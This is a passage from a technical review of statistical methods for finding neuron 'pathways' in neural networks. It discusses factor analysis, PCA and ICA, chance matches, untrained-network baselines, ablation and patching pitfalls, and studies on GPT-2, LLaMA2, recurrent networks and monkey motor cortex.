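After using each fifth of the inputs as the test set once, the analyst chooses the number of factors, K, with the highest average test likelihood. Adding factors never worsens the fit to the training inputs, but a factor that only reproduces chance correlations lowers the likelihood of new inputs.

For the three neurons with loadings 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the determinant of the correlation matrix is 0.66. A correct one-factor model therefore has a higher log-likelihood than a model with no factors, by an average of −½ ln 0.66, or 0.21, per new input. Over 100 new inputs the average difference adds up to 21, which makes the data about a billion times more probable under the one-factor model.

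The test inputs must be separate from the training inputs. If tokens from one document fall in both sets, factors for that document's topic will seem to generalize.

PCA requires a different test, because its error in reconstructing a new input never rises as the number of components, K, increases. PCA computes the component scores from the same activations it then reconstructs. One solution is to hold out neurons as well as inputs, as *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) does.

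With all of these methods, the chosen number of factors, K, depends on the number of inputs as well as on the network. With more inputs, weaker factors become distinguishable from noise and begin to improve predictions, so K usually grows. K is best understood as the number of pathways that the inputs used can support.

### Chance matches with known features

Naming pathways involves many more comparisons. The 2023 study matched functional groups to feature groups when their correlation exceeded 0.2 in absolute value, and it used the same threshold for 72 essays as for 407.

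If two variables are unrelated, their correlation across M independent essays is typically about 1/√(M − 1) in size, or 0.12 for 72 essays. The expected number of false matches is the chance that such a correlation exceeds 0.2, multiplied by the number of pairs.

| Models compared | Essays | Pairs of groups | Chance of exceeding 0.2 | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization, main idea | 407 | 125 × 114 | 0.005% | 0.7 |
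| Language, main idea | 341 | 93 × 95 | 0.02% | 2 |
| Organization, language | 275 | 110 × 86 | 0.09% | 8 |
| Support, main idea | 260 | 64 × 94 | 0.12% | 7 |
| Organization, support | 144 | 68 × 63 | 1.6% | 70 |
| Language, support | 72 | 38 × 38 | 9.2% | 130 |

In the smallest comparison, about 130 of 1,444 pairs would pass even if the groups and features were unrelated. Each functional group has 38 chances to match, so about 97 percent of the groups would count as aligned by chance.

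The groups also had to be important, meaning they correlated above 0.2 with at least one of five quantities: the two models' predictions, their errors and the difference between them. By chance, between 3 and 14 of the 38 groups would be both important and aligned, depending on how closely the five quantities are related. Fiacco and colleagues report 13. They call this comparison an outlier and suggest that the small number of essays made it noisier.

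Chance can't explain the results for 407 essays in the same way, because fewer than one false match is expected and 22 groups were both important and aligned. The main doubt is whether those matches come from confounding, such as the overlap between prompts and schools.

A stricter threshold would make the comparisons more equal. To keep the risk of even one false match at 5 percent, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.47 with 72 essays and 0.23 with 407. These figures still assume that essays are independent, although essays on the same prompt resemble each other. To avoid that assumption, the analyst can shuffle the feature values among essays on the same prompt, count the matches, and repeat this many times. The counts show how many matches to expect from chance and prompts together.

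### Rank correlations across neurons

In their 2019 study, Fiacco and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every best match between probe weights and loadings, even for values of ρ as low as 0.04. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no relationship.

This p-value applies to a pathway chosen in advance, but the published pathway is the best of 15 to 175. If each of 175 unrelated pathways has a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵, or 16 percent. For the networks with 35 and 40 pathways, that chance is 3 to 4 percent. Choosing the best pathway therefore weakens the evidence, though it can't explain every match if the p-values are otherwise correct.

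Treating neurons as independent observations poses a more serious problem. The usual test assumes that, without a real relationship, ρ across N neurons varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1). For ρ = 0.04 to reach p < 0.001, it must be about 3.3 standard deviations from zero, which requires about 6,800 neurons. With 500 neurons, ρ would have to be at least 0.15. The study does not give the number of neurons.

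Suppose the 6,800 neurons were 68 distinct neurons with 100 copies of each. The copies would add no information, so the true standard deviation of ρ would be about 0.12 instead of 0.012, and unrelated lists would produce a ρ of at least 0.04 in absolute value about three quarters of the time. Real neurons are not exact copies, but the neurons in a pathway are active together, so their loadings and probe weights are not independent evidence.

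The sample in this study is the inputs, since the table already contains every neuron of interest. A better test shuffles the labels among the inputs, trains a new probe on the shuffled labels, and records its best match among all the pathways. Repeating this a thousand times gives the distribution of the best match under chance. This distribution accounts for selecting the best match and for the dependence between neurons, without a formula for ρ.

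### Agreement between halves of the data

The analyst can also check whether the same loadings appear in new data. To do this, the analyst splits the inputs at random into two halves, extracts pathways from each half, pairs them by the similarity of their loadings, and repeats this with other splits. *Delineating between-subject heterogeneity in alpha networks with Spatio-Spectral Eigenmodes*, a study of brain rhythms, uses 500 random splits and refits PCA on both halves each time.

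Even for a real pathway, loadings estimated from two halves of the inputs shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly. For the earlier pathway of 20 neurons, among 768 neurons recorded on 407 inputs, loadings from all the inputs have a cosine of 0.82 with the true ones, but loadings from the two halves have a cosine of only about 0.48 with each other. That is still far above chance, since two unrelated lists of 768 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, and the best match among a hundred unrelated candidates would reach about 0.1.

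High agreement between the halves can also be misleading. If the activations aren't standardized, PCA will return a single high-variance neuron, such as neuron 4 in the earlier example, from both halves. Splitting by document or prompt instead of by token prevents agreement that comes only from shared topics. If two components have nearly equal variances, the halves may mix them differently, so it helps to compare the subspaces as well as the individual pathways.

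### Untrained networks

Neural network activity easily exceeds a shuffled-column baseline, because all the neurons respond to the same input and so correlate even if the weights are random. To find out whether training created a pathway, the analyst can run the same inputs through an untrained copy of the network and repeat the whole analysis.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies from before training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained models a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

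The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model explain each one from the texts that activated it. They then tested whether the model could use the explanation to tell which marked tokens had really activated the feature. In many settings, scores for trained and random networks were similar, while those for the control were near chance. Random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones among the smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones.

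Text itself is a likely source of the structure. Words recur, most are rare, and even a random network produces similar activations each time it processes the same word. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, so this measure did distinguish the two kinds of network.

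Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, report a similar result for explained variance. Their autoencoders explained 80 to 90 percent of the variance in nearly every part of the trained Pythia-70M, and autoencoders for the untrained version explained about the same fraction. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that training gives the activations a structure better suited to producing language, rather than making them more regular.

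To show that the untrained activations are not just noise, they calculate that 32 active features could explain at most 6.35 percent of the variance of 512 independent, normally distributed values. This limit is too low because it assumes that the features cover coordinates chosen without regard to their size. Keeping the 32 largest of the 512 values on each input would capture about 32 percent of the variance. The conclusion still holds, because the 80 to 90 percent explained in the untrained activations is far higher than that.

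These experiments used autoencoders, but the same caution applies to factor loadings, which also summarize regularities that may come from the text. A pathway that exists before training can be a real response to the input, but the network didn't learn it. A pathway can also pass the test without being interesting. The dominant first component in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, for example, is absent from untrained copies but may do little more than mark a few unusual tokens.

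Measures of computation may distinguish trained from random networks better than measures of activity. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how strongly each feature entering a part of the network affects each feature leaving it. Far fewer of these effects were sizeable in trained networks than in networks with random weights.

### Oscillations from smooth data

Even a strong, reproducible component may come only from smoothness in the data. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that merely change gradually or are shifted copies of each other in time. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording note that smoothness in space has the same effect. For example, PCA on patches of natural images gives wave patterns.

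If many neurons each follow an independent random walk, adding a small random amount to their previous activation at every moment, they share no factor. But each neuron's activation at one moment is close to its activation at the next, so rows of the activation matrix that are close in time are similar. The combinations of moments that capture the most variance are then cosine waves. The first component's activity follows half a cycle over the recording, the second a full cycle and the third one and a half. Component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 percent for the first, 15 percent for the second and 7 percent for the third.

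A 75 percent rule would therefore keep two pathways from neurons that have nothing in common. Plotted against each other, the two would form a neat curve that looks like an orderly process. Ordinary parallel analysis would also keep them, because shuffling the activations in each column destroys their smoothness and makes the estimated noise level far too low. *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) studies a related problem, known to economists, in the eigenvalues of large covariance matrices.

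The essays in the 2023 study have no order in time, so this problem does not affect them. It can arise when rows are successive tokens of one text or successive stages of training, and it can also arise across columns. Suppose an analyst records one coordinate of a transformer after each of 32 layers, and each layer adds an independent random amount with the same variance. The first component then explains 81 percent of the variance, with loadings that rise smoothly from the first layer to the last. It looks like a pathway running through the whole network, although the layers' contributions are unrelated.

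For ordered rows, a fairer baseline keeps the smoothness and removes only the alignment between neurons. The analyst can shift each neuron's activity by a different random amount of time, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and repeat the PCA. If this produces similar waves with similar shares of the variance, there is no reason to treat the original waves as pathways. For layers, the remedy is again to record what each layer adds.

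## Whether a pathway does anything in the network

A pathway can be stronger than expected by chance, reappear in new data and be absent from untrained networks, yet have no effect on the network's output. Loadings describe only how neurons vary together, so they don't show how later layers use that activity. To find out, an analyst has to look at the outgoing weights, or change the activity and measure the output.

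### Loadings and outgoing weights

Suppose an output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, with weight wⱼ for neuron j. Raising pathway k by one unit changes neuron j by its loading, so it changes the output by

w₁λ₁ₖ + w₂λ₂ₖ + … + w_Nλ_Nₖ.

This sum can be zero even if every loading is large. Suppose two neurons have outgoing weights of 1 and −1. A strong pathway has loadings of 10 and 10, and a weak one has loadings of 0.1 and −0.1. Raising the strong pathway by one unit changes the output by 10 − 10 = 0, while raising the weak one changes it by 0.2. The strong pathway accounts for 99.99 percent of the variance the two explain, but all the variation in the output comes from the weak one. PCA would rank the strong pathway first, and a 75 or 95 percent rule would discard the weak one.

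Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, describe directions orthogonal to the readout weights as output-null, because activity along them stays within the layer. In a recurrent network, output-null activity can still affect the output later through other neurons. In a network with many layers, the formula holds only for small changes, with the gradient of the output in place of the weights. The gradient varies with the input, so intervening on a pathway is often easier than calculating its effect.

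A correlation between a pathway and the output doesn't show that the pathway affects the output either. Suppose one property of the text, such as a capital letter, drives several neurons that have no connections to each other. Later layers use one of these neurons, but the analyst records only the others. The recorded neurons load together on a pathway whose activity correlates strongly with the output, but removing the pathway doesn't change the output. The correlations in the 2019 study by Fiacco and colleagues could not rule this out.

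### Shifting and ablating a pathway

In the factor model, raising factor k by an amount δ changes the activations by δλₖ, where λₖ is column k of the loading matrix. The analyst should therefore shift a pathway by adding a multiple of its loadings. Adding the scoring weights instead can change neurons that do not respond to the pathway. In the earlier example of a signal and a disturbance, the weights were (1, −1), so adding them would lower neuron 2, which carries only the disturbance.

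Ablating a pathway requires both the scoring weights and the loadings.

1. Estimate the pathway's activity on the input as f̂ₖ = bₖ·(x − μ), where bₖ holds its scoring weights.
2. Subtract f̂ₖλₖ from the activations.
3. Run the rest of the network on the result.

Bartlett's weights suit this purpose because their product with the pathway's own loadings is 1 and their product with any other pathway's loadings is 0. The subtraction therefore sets the pathway's Bartlett score to exactly 0 and leaves the other pathways' scores unchanged. If the factor model is correct, it also removes all of each neuron's covariance with the factor. For the three neurons with loadings 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the input (2, 0, 0) has a Bartlett score of 1.92, and ablation changes it to (0.27, −1.15, −0.58). Regression weights pull scores towards 0, so using them in this example would leave 17 percent of each neuron's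 covariance with the factor.

A common shortcut removes the activity's whole projection onto the loadings, which uses the loadings for reading as well as writing. With a single factor, this also removes all the covariance, but the reading includes more unrelated activity (a variance of 0.29 instead of 0.20 in the example). If two pathways share neurons, the shortcut also removes part of the second pathway.

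The crudest method is to hold every neuron whose loading exceeds a cutoff at a constant value. This removes everything those neurons do, including their part in other pathways and the activity they don't share with other neurons.

### What to compare an ablation with

Almost any large intervention harms a network, so lower performance is weak evidence on its own. Several comparisons make it stronger:

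- The analyst can ablate random neurons, equal in number and similar in layer, variance and average activation. For a shift, the equivalent is a random combination of other pathways' loadings with the same length.
- Ablating another pathway with similar variance shows whether the effect is specific to this one.
- If a pathway tracks negation, ablating it should harm answers about negated sentences more than answers about other sentences.
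- Raising the pathway should have the opposite effect to lowering it, at least for small shifts.

Replacing activations with zero instead of their averages may remove both a pathway and a constant that the network depends on, like the very large activations in LLaMA2-7B.

If an ablation has no effect, the pathway may still be involved, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model had to complete with the name that appears only once. The model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' output scores, averaged 3.73. A sparse autoencoder produced features that were far more active for one name than for others, and ablating one of them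 lowered the preference by 0.7. But with fifteen such features ablated at once, the model still got 98 percent of the prompts right.

These fifteen features explained only 31 percent of the variance in the activations, so the names could easily have been represented elsewhere. Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). This result comes from one small model and one task and may not generalize, but it is a reason to be wary of choosing pathways by how closely they match a label.

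### When an intervention creates the effect

A large effect can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) examined subspace patching, in which a researcher runs a network on two inputs and copies the activity along one direction from the first run to the second. Even if the output changes to match the first input, the direction may not represent whatever differs between the inputs.

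A two-neuron example shows the problem. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 when the input has a property and −1 when it doesn't, but its outgoing weight is 0. Neuron 2 has an outgoing weight of 1, but its activation is always 0. Neither neuron transmits the property, so the output is 0 for both inputs. Suppose the researcher copies activity along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from an input with the property, (1, 0), to one without it, (−1, 0). Matching the two inputs along the diagonal requires adding 1 to both activations, which gives (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 because the intervention has activated neuron 2, which is normally inactive.

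Copying both neurons in full gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0, so a sensible check is to copy the whole layer and see whether the effect persists. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions of this kind in GPT-2 Small on the same name-completion task that Munigety later used.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that Makelov and colleagues defined an illusion so broadly that it included explanations most researchers would accept, and that their practical examples came from how they trained and evaluated the directions. The whole-layer check can miss real effects. If one pathway raises the output by 1 and another lowers it by 1, copying the layer changes nothing. A mismatch between the two interventions is a reason to investigate further, but it does not settle whether the direction is real.

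Shifting a pathway along its loadings partly protects against this problem. A neuron that never varies has no covariance with any factor, so its loading is 0. The same holds for any combination of neurons that never varies. In the example, the loadings point along neuron 1 alone, and a shift along them correctly has no effect. Directions trained to produce the largest possible effect lack this protection. A large enough shift along the loadings can also push neurons to values they never normally reach.

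### Functional networks in language models

Liu, Gao and colleagues carried out the best-known ablations of ICA components in language models. They borrowed the term "functional network" from brain imaging for a group of neurons that are active together. They recorded the feed-forward outputs of every layer in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base, extracted ten networks with ICA, and masked the neurons whose loadings exceeded a cutoff.

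The table shows the results for GPT-2 after further training on each task. The scores are accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD, which uses F1 multiplied by 100. The ten networks generally contained less than 2 percent of the 9,216 neurons.

| Data set | Task | No masking | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Judge grammar | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| MRPC | Recognize paraphrases | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
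| QQP | Match duplicate questions | 87.6 | 87.2 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | Judge sentiment | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
| MNLI | Judge entailment | 68.5 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| QNLI | Match questions to answers | 87.5 | 85.7 | 68.1 |
| AG News | Classify news by topic | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| SQuAD | Answer questions | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 |

On every task, masking the networks hurt performance more than masking at least seven times as many random neurons. The neurons that ICA selects clearly matter to GPT-2, but it is less clear that their grouping into networks matters.

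Liu, Gao and colleagues also masked the ten networks one at a time on AG News. Masking any one of six networks lowered accuracy by about two percentage points or less, while masking any one of the other four lowered it by between 16 and 29 points. One of those four, with 36 neurons, reduced accuracy to 57.5 percent when masked, almost as low as the 55.6 percent from masking all ten together. Size did not explain the difference, since masking one of the two 15-neuron networks left accuracy at 84.8 percent and masking the other reduced it to 67.5 percent.

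The networks also seem to overlap heavily. Their sizes add up to 366 neurons, but in a related experiment on the same data, ten networks contained only 86 distinct neurons in total. If the networks were the same in both experiments, the average neuron belonged to more than four of them. The effect of the four harmful networks may therefore come from a few neurons they share.

Very large activations could produce such a pattern. ICA loadings are in the units of the activations unless the analyst standardizes the neurons, a step that Liu, Gao and colleagues do not mention, so a fixed cutoff tends to select neurons whose activations vary a lot. The random masks do not rule out this explanation. If one or two exceptional neurons caused the damage, most random masks would miss them, because a random 15 percent of neurons misses any particular neuron 85 percent of the time and both neurons in any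 particular pair 72 percent of the time. A better control would mask neurons that belong to none of the networks but have equally large activations.

The larger models broke down more completely. With ten networks masked, Qwen's accuracy was 0 on five of seven tasks and below 2 percent on the others. Random guessing would give about 50 percent on a task with two answers, so these scores mean that Qwen had stopped producing usable answers. Liu, Gao and colleagues also note that the models could no longer write coherent text. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether the networks serve particular tasks.

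The only random control for these two models is one news summary by ChatGLM3, which was still readable with a random 15 percent of neurons masked. Masking single networks, which contained between 0.7 and 3.5 percent of the neurons, often produced nonsense, including long strings of repeated numbers. Yet masking the largest network, with 4,016 neurons, left the summary largely readable, so here too the number of neurons did not determine the damage.

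In the reverse experiment, Liu, Gao and colleagues kept the neurons in the networks and masked all the others. GPT-2 regained its full accuracy on AG News with 1,606 neurons, or 17 percent, drawn from 512 networks. They did not report its accuracy with 1,606 random neurons. The attention layers also still worked normally, so the model was not running on those neurons alone.

Some of the apparent recoveries are uninformative. On CoLA, Qwen and ChatGLM3 both scored exactly 69.13 percent with 64, 128, 256 and 512 networks kept. These identical scores suggest that both models gave a single answer for every sentence, which requires little ability.

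### Whether the networks recur

Liu, Gao and colleagues also checked whether the networks recur across texts. They extracted ten template networks from a pooled set of news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, then ran ICA separately on new samples. A network matched a template if the neurons they shared made up more than 20 percent of the distinct neurons in the two combined, so two networks of 30 neurons each would need to share more than ten.

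GPT-2 had 2,716 matches across the four kinds of text, Qwen had 648 and ChatGLM3 had 19. Two random sets of 30 neurons in GPT-2 would share about 0.1 neurons on average, so chance can't explain the matches there. But neurons with very large activations would repeatedly pass the cutoff and produce matches even without stable groups.

Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions among more networks than ten components can capture in a short text. This is possible, but the near absence of matches in ChatGLM3 is equally consistent with ICA failing to find stable components from a few tokens. Longer texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

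### Pruning and fingerprinting

If functional networks are units of computation, preserving them should help when removing parts of a model to make it smaller. Liu, Ning and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter models by running ICA on each layer and keeping every neuron that belonged to at least one functional network.

They compared the result with FLAP, a method that scores neurons individually by how much their activity fluctuates. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Both methods used the same correction, a constant added to compensate for the missing neurons.

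| Model | Share pruned | Original | Functional networks | FLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 20% | 11.3 | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 20% | 11.6 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 30% | 11.3 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 30% | 11.6 | 25.5 | 23.9 |

The networks were slightly ahead at 20 percent and more clearly behind at 30 percent. Without the correction, they were slightly ahead in both models at 20 percent. At 30 percent, they were slightly ahead in LLaMA2-7B-chat but behind in Vicuna-7B. The study does not include random pruning.

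The method also hardly treats the networks as units. Liu, Ning and colleagues divided 3,200 texts into groups of 40 and extracted 128 networks from each group, giving 10,240 per layer. A LLaMA2-7B layer has 11,008 of these neurons. With nearly as many networks as neurons, whether a neuron belongs to at least one network is more like a measure of its individual importance than a sign that it is part of a group. The pruning results show that ICA is a reasonable way to find useful neurons, but not that the benefit comes from keeping whole groups together.

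*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses functional networks to detect whether one language model derives from another. It extracts 64 networks from each model, averages the activations of each network's neurons at every token, and correlates these averages between the models. Each of the 64 × 64 correlations is averaged over ten texts, and the highest is the score.

The chat version of LLaMA2-7B scored 0.95 against the base model and 0.83 against Llemma, a descendant of LLaMA2 trained on another 700 billion tokens. It scored only 0.30 against Amber and 0.21 against OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture but were trained independently. Patterns of shared activity thus survive a lot of further training. However, the study does not test what the networks do, and a pathway with no influence on the output would serve equally well as a fingerprint. A plain average is also a crude estimate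 of pathway activity, for the same reasons as a loading-weighted sum.

### A microprocessor with known functions

Nobody has a complete account of how a language model works, so its pathways can't be compared with one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 from the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up three video games, and used the methods to analyse the activity.

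One method was non-negative matrix factorization. Like factor analysis, it describes many signals with a few components, but it requires the components' weights and activity to be zero or positive and has no uniquenesses. Jonas and Kording extracted six components from the chip's activity while it ran the game Space Invaders and compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. One component closely followed the clock, which times the processor's steps, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

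These matches are excellent by the standards of pathway research, and the signals are essential to the chip, but the components don't explain how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording conclude that the analysis gave little insight into how the processor handles information. They note that it could capture only linear relationships, and that starting up a game uses a narrow range of the chip's operations. Activations recorded from one kind of text likewise cover only a narrow range of a network's operations.

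Ablation did not solve the problem. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Others were necessary for only one game, but they carry out basic operations, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for that game and not the others, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording suggest that ablations would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. For a language model, this would mean comparing inputs that differ in one respect, rather than relying on overall performance on broad tasks such as sentiment or news classification.

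### Latent circuits in recurrent networks

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) used factors that influence each other. They trained recurrent networks of 50 units on a task that neuroscientists also give to monkeys. A cue indicates whether colour or motion matters, and then a coloured, moving stimulus appears. If colour matters, the correct choice is right for red and left for green. If motion matters, the correct choice is the direction of motion.

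Their model writes the activations as x = Qf, where f holds the activity of eight nodes and Q acts as the loading matrix. It also specifies how the nodes drive each other over time:

df/dt = −f + max(0, Wf + Vu).

Here u contains the task's inputs, W contains the connections between nodes, and V contains the connections from the inputs to the nodes. The circuit must also produce the right choices. Each node corresponds to a particular input or output, so the analyst can't rotate the nodes freely, as they could rotate the factors in factor analysis. Good fits to the same network gave nearly identical circuits, with an average correlation of 0.98 between their connections.

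In the fitted circuit, the node for the motion cue inhibits the nodes for colour, and the node for the colour cue inhibits those for motion. Langdon and Engel tested this in the original network. To alter the connection from node j to node i, they added a multiple of qᵢqⱼᵀ to the original network's connection matrix, where qᵢ is column i of Q. The latent circuit correctly predicted the effects of two such changes. Weakening the inhibition from the motion cue to colour made colour influence choices on trials where only motion should count. Weakening the connection from red to the right-hand choice made that choice less frequent on colour trials.

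Explained variance would not have been enough to identify this mechanism. PCA also described the activity well, with the first eight principal components accounting for 97.9 percent of the variance, but it does not provide connections between components that could be tested.

Langdon and Engel then compared the circuit with a linear decoder trained to read the direction of motion from the activations. Motion was equally visible along the decoder's axis whether or not it was relevant, but irrelevant motion was suppressed along the circuit's motion axis. Stimulating the network along the circuit's axis shifted its choices on motion trials, while stimulating it by the same amount along the decoder's axis had little effect.

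The comparison shows that information can be decoded along a direction that has little influence on the network's behaviour. However, it is somewhat unfair to the decoder, because the decoder's weights are a filter for reading activity, and stimulation requires a pattern of activity to add. The columns of Q serve as both because they are orthogonal and have length 1. Stimulating along the decoder's pattern, or along factor loadings, would show how much of Q's advantage comes from modelling the connections.

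Langdon and Engel also applied their model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, with 727 and 574 neurons. They again found that irrelevant information was suppressed, whereas earlier analyses of the same recordings had found little suppression. When they fixed the connections between nodes at zero, the suppression became weaker, as in the earlier analyses. They couldn't stimulate the monkeys' neurons along the two sets of axes, but irrelevant information was less suppressed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, as one would expect if suppression helps them choose correctly.

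### Factors that constrain learning

A brain–computer interface gives a different kind of evidence, because the researcher decides how neural activity affects the outcome. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded about 90 neural units in the motor cortex of monkeys that moved a cursor with neural activity alone.

1. Fit a factor model with ten factors to the recorded activity.
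2. Compute the factor scores at each moment and use them to set the cursor's velocity, with a mapping that the monkey can use easily.
3. Change the mapping and measure how well the monkey learns the new one.

Some new mappings changed how the factors moved the cursor but left the factors intact. For example, if two neurons always rise and fall together, such a mapping might move the cursor left instead of right when both rise. Other mappings changed how the neurons contributed to the factors, so that good control required combinations of activity outside the original ten-dimensional space, such as one of those two neurons rising while the other falls.

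The monkeys learned mappings that used the existing factor space, usually within a single session, but had much more trouble with mappings that required activity outside it. Sadtler and colleagues chose the two kinds of mapping to be similarly difficult at first, so the difference was not simply due to a harder starting point. The factor space therefore captured a constraint on the activity the monkeys could produce in a short time, as well as summarizing the recordings.

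The constraint is not absolute, since Oby, Golub and colleagues (2019) report in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* that monkeys could learn mappings outside the original space with several days of practice. The constraint also applies to the space as a whole rather than to individual factors, because rotating the ten factors would leave the same combinations of activity inside and outside it. Because the experimenters connected the factors to the cursor themselves, the experiment doesn't show that any single factor drives the monkey's ordinary arm movements.

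## Factor models fitted to large language models

The brain–computer interface study used one set of ten factors for all of a monkey's recorded activity. A single set is less suitable for a large language model, which may represent more features (properties of the input, such as its topic or language) than it has neurons. This is possible if only a few features are active at once.

Suppose two neurons represent three features, and exactly one feature is active on each input. The features occur equally often and produce the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. Both neurons have mean 0, and their covariance is (0 − 0.43 + 0.43)/3 = 0. Factor analysis works from covariances, so it finds no factors, even though the data form three distinct groups. PCA finds two components of equal variance, so their directions are arbitrary.

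Suppose the features also vary in strength. When the feature (−0.5, 0.87) gets stronger, neuron 1 falls and neuron 2 rises, but when (−0.5, −0.87) gets stronger, both fall. The neurons are therefore negatively correlated in one region of activation space (where each input is a point and each neuron is an axis) and positively correlated in another. A single covariance matrix for all inputs averages the two relationships.

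Factor analysis also assumes normally distributed factors, which are almost never exactly zero, and it can't have more factors than neurons. Three recent methods each relax some of these restrictions.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran and colleagues divide activation space into regions and fit a small factor model in each. Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described this technique, the mixture of factor analyzers, in 1996. In region r, the model is

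x = μᵣ + Λᵣf + ε.

Each region has its own mean μᵣ and loadings Λᵣ, while all regions share uniquenesses Ψ. Fitting and using the model takes six steps.

1. Choose the number of regions and the number of factors in each.
2. Find starting means with K-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each activation vector to the nearest mean and then recomputes the means. Start with random loadings and equal weights πᵣ, where πᵣ is the share of inputs expected in region r.
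3. Adjust all the parameters by gradient descent to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. The density of one activation vector is p(x) = Σᵣ πᵣ Normal(x; μᵣ, ΛᵣΛᵣᵀ + Ψ).
4. Calculate the probability that an activation vector belongs to region r, which is πᵣ Normal(x; μᵣ, ΛᵣΛᵣᵀ + Ψ) / p(x).
5. Estimate the activity within each region by applying the regression formula for factor scores to x − μᵣ. Call the result f̂ᵣ.
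6. Reconstruct the activations as the average of μᵣ + Λᵣf̂ᵣ over regions, weighted by the probabilities from step 4.

For example, suppose two equally common regions have one factor each and uniquenesses of 1. Region A has mean (0, 0) and loadings (2, 0), and region B has mean (4, 0) and loadings (0, 2). The activation vector (2.5, 0) is closer to B's mean, but it has a 62 percent probability of belonging to A because neuron 1 has a variance of 5 in A and 1 in B. The vector's estimated activity is 1.0 on A's factor and 0 on B's. With thousands of neurons, small differences in fit add up, and one region usually gets almost all the probability.

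### Reading a local loading

A global loading describes how a neuron changes across the whole data set. A local loading describes how it departs from a region's mean for inputs in that region only. In the example, neuron 1 has a loading of 2 in region A and 0 in region B.

A neuron can have a local loading of 0 and still be related to what the region represents. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every text about films and 0 on all others. It would have a large loading on a global factor for films. But its activation is constant within a region for films, so its local loadings there are 0, and its activity appears only in the region's mean.

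The covariance matrix for all inputs shows how the two kinds of structure combine:

Cov(x) = Σᵣ πᵣΛᵣΛᵣᵀ + Ψ + Σᵣ πᵣ(μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ.

The first sum is the shared variation within regions, and the last is the variation between the regions' means. A global factor model has to account for both with one set of loadings.

Local loadings are still subject to rotation. A rotation of ten factors has 45 free angles, and each region's factors can rotate separately, so a mixture of 32,000 regions with ten factors each leaves 1.44 million angles undetermined. The third factor in one region also does not correspond to the third factor in another.

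Shafran and colleagues label individual loadings as mainly about meaning or mainly about form, and report that annotators rarely chose "no pattern". This doesn't show that the fitted axes are special, because a rotated axis in the same region might look just as orderly. The human annotators also agreed only weakly on these labels, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

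### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues fitted three mixtures to each of four layers, two from Gemma-2-2B and two from Llama-3.1-8B. The three mixtures had about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten factors in every region. They fitted each mixture to 100 million activation vectors. The largest mixture for a Llama layer has about 1.4 billion loadings and means.

Some regions cover one token in different contexts, such as "National", while others cover a broader theme, such as film genres. In the "National" region, shifting activations along one loading raises the scores of words like "League" and "Hockey", and shifting them along another raises the scores of "Commission" and "Congress". In the film genre region, moving towards the mean promotes "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom", and one loading promotes "detective" and "espionage". The local loadings therefore distinguish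 between similar inputs.

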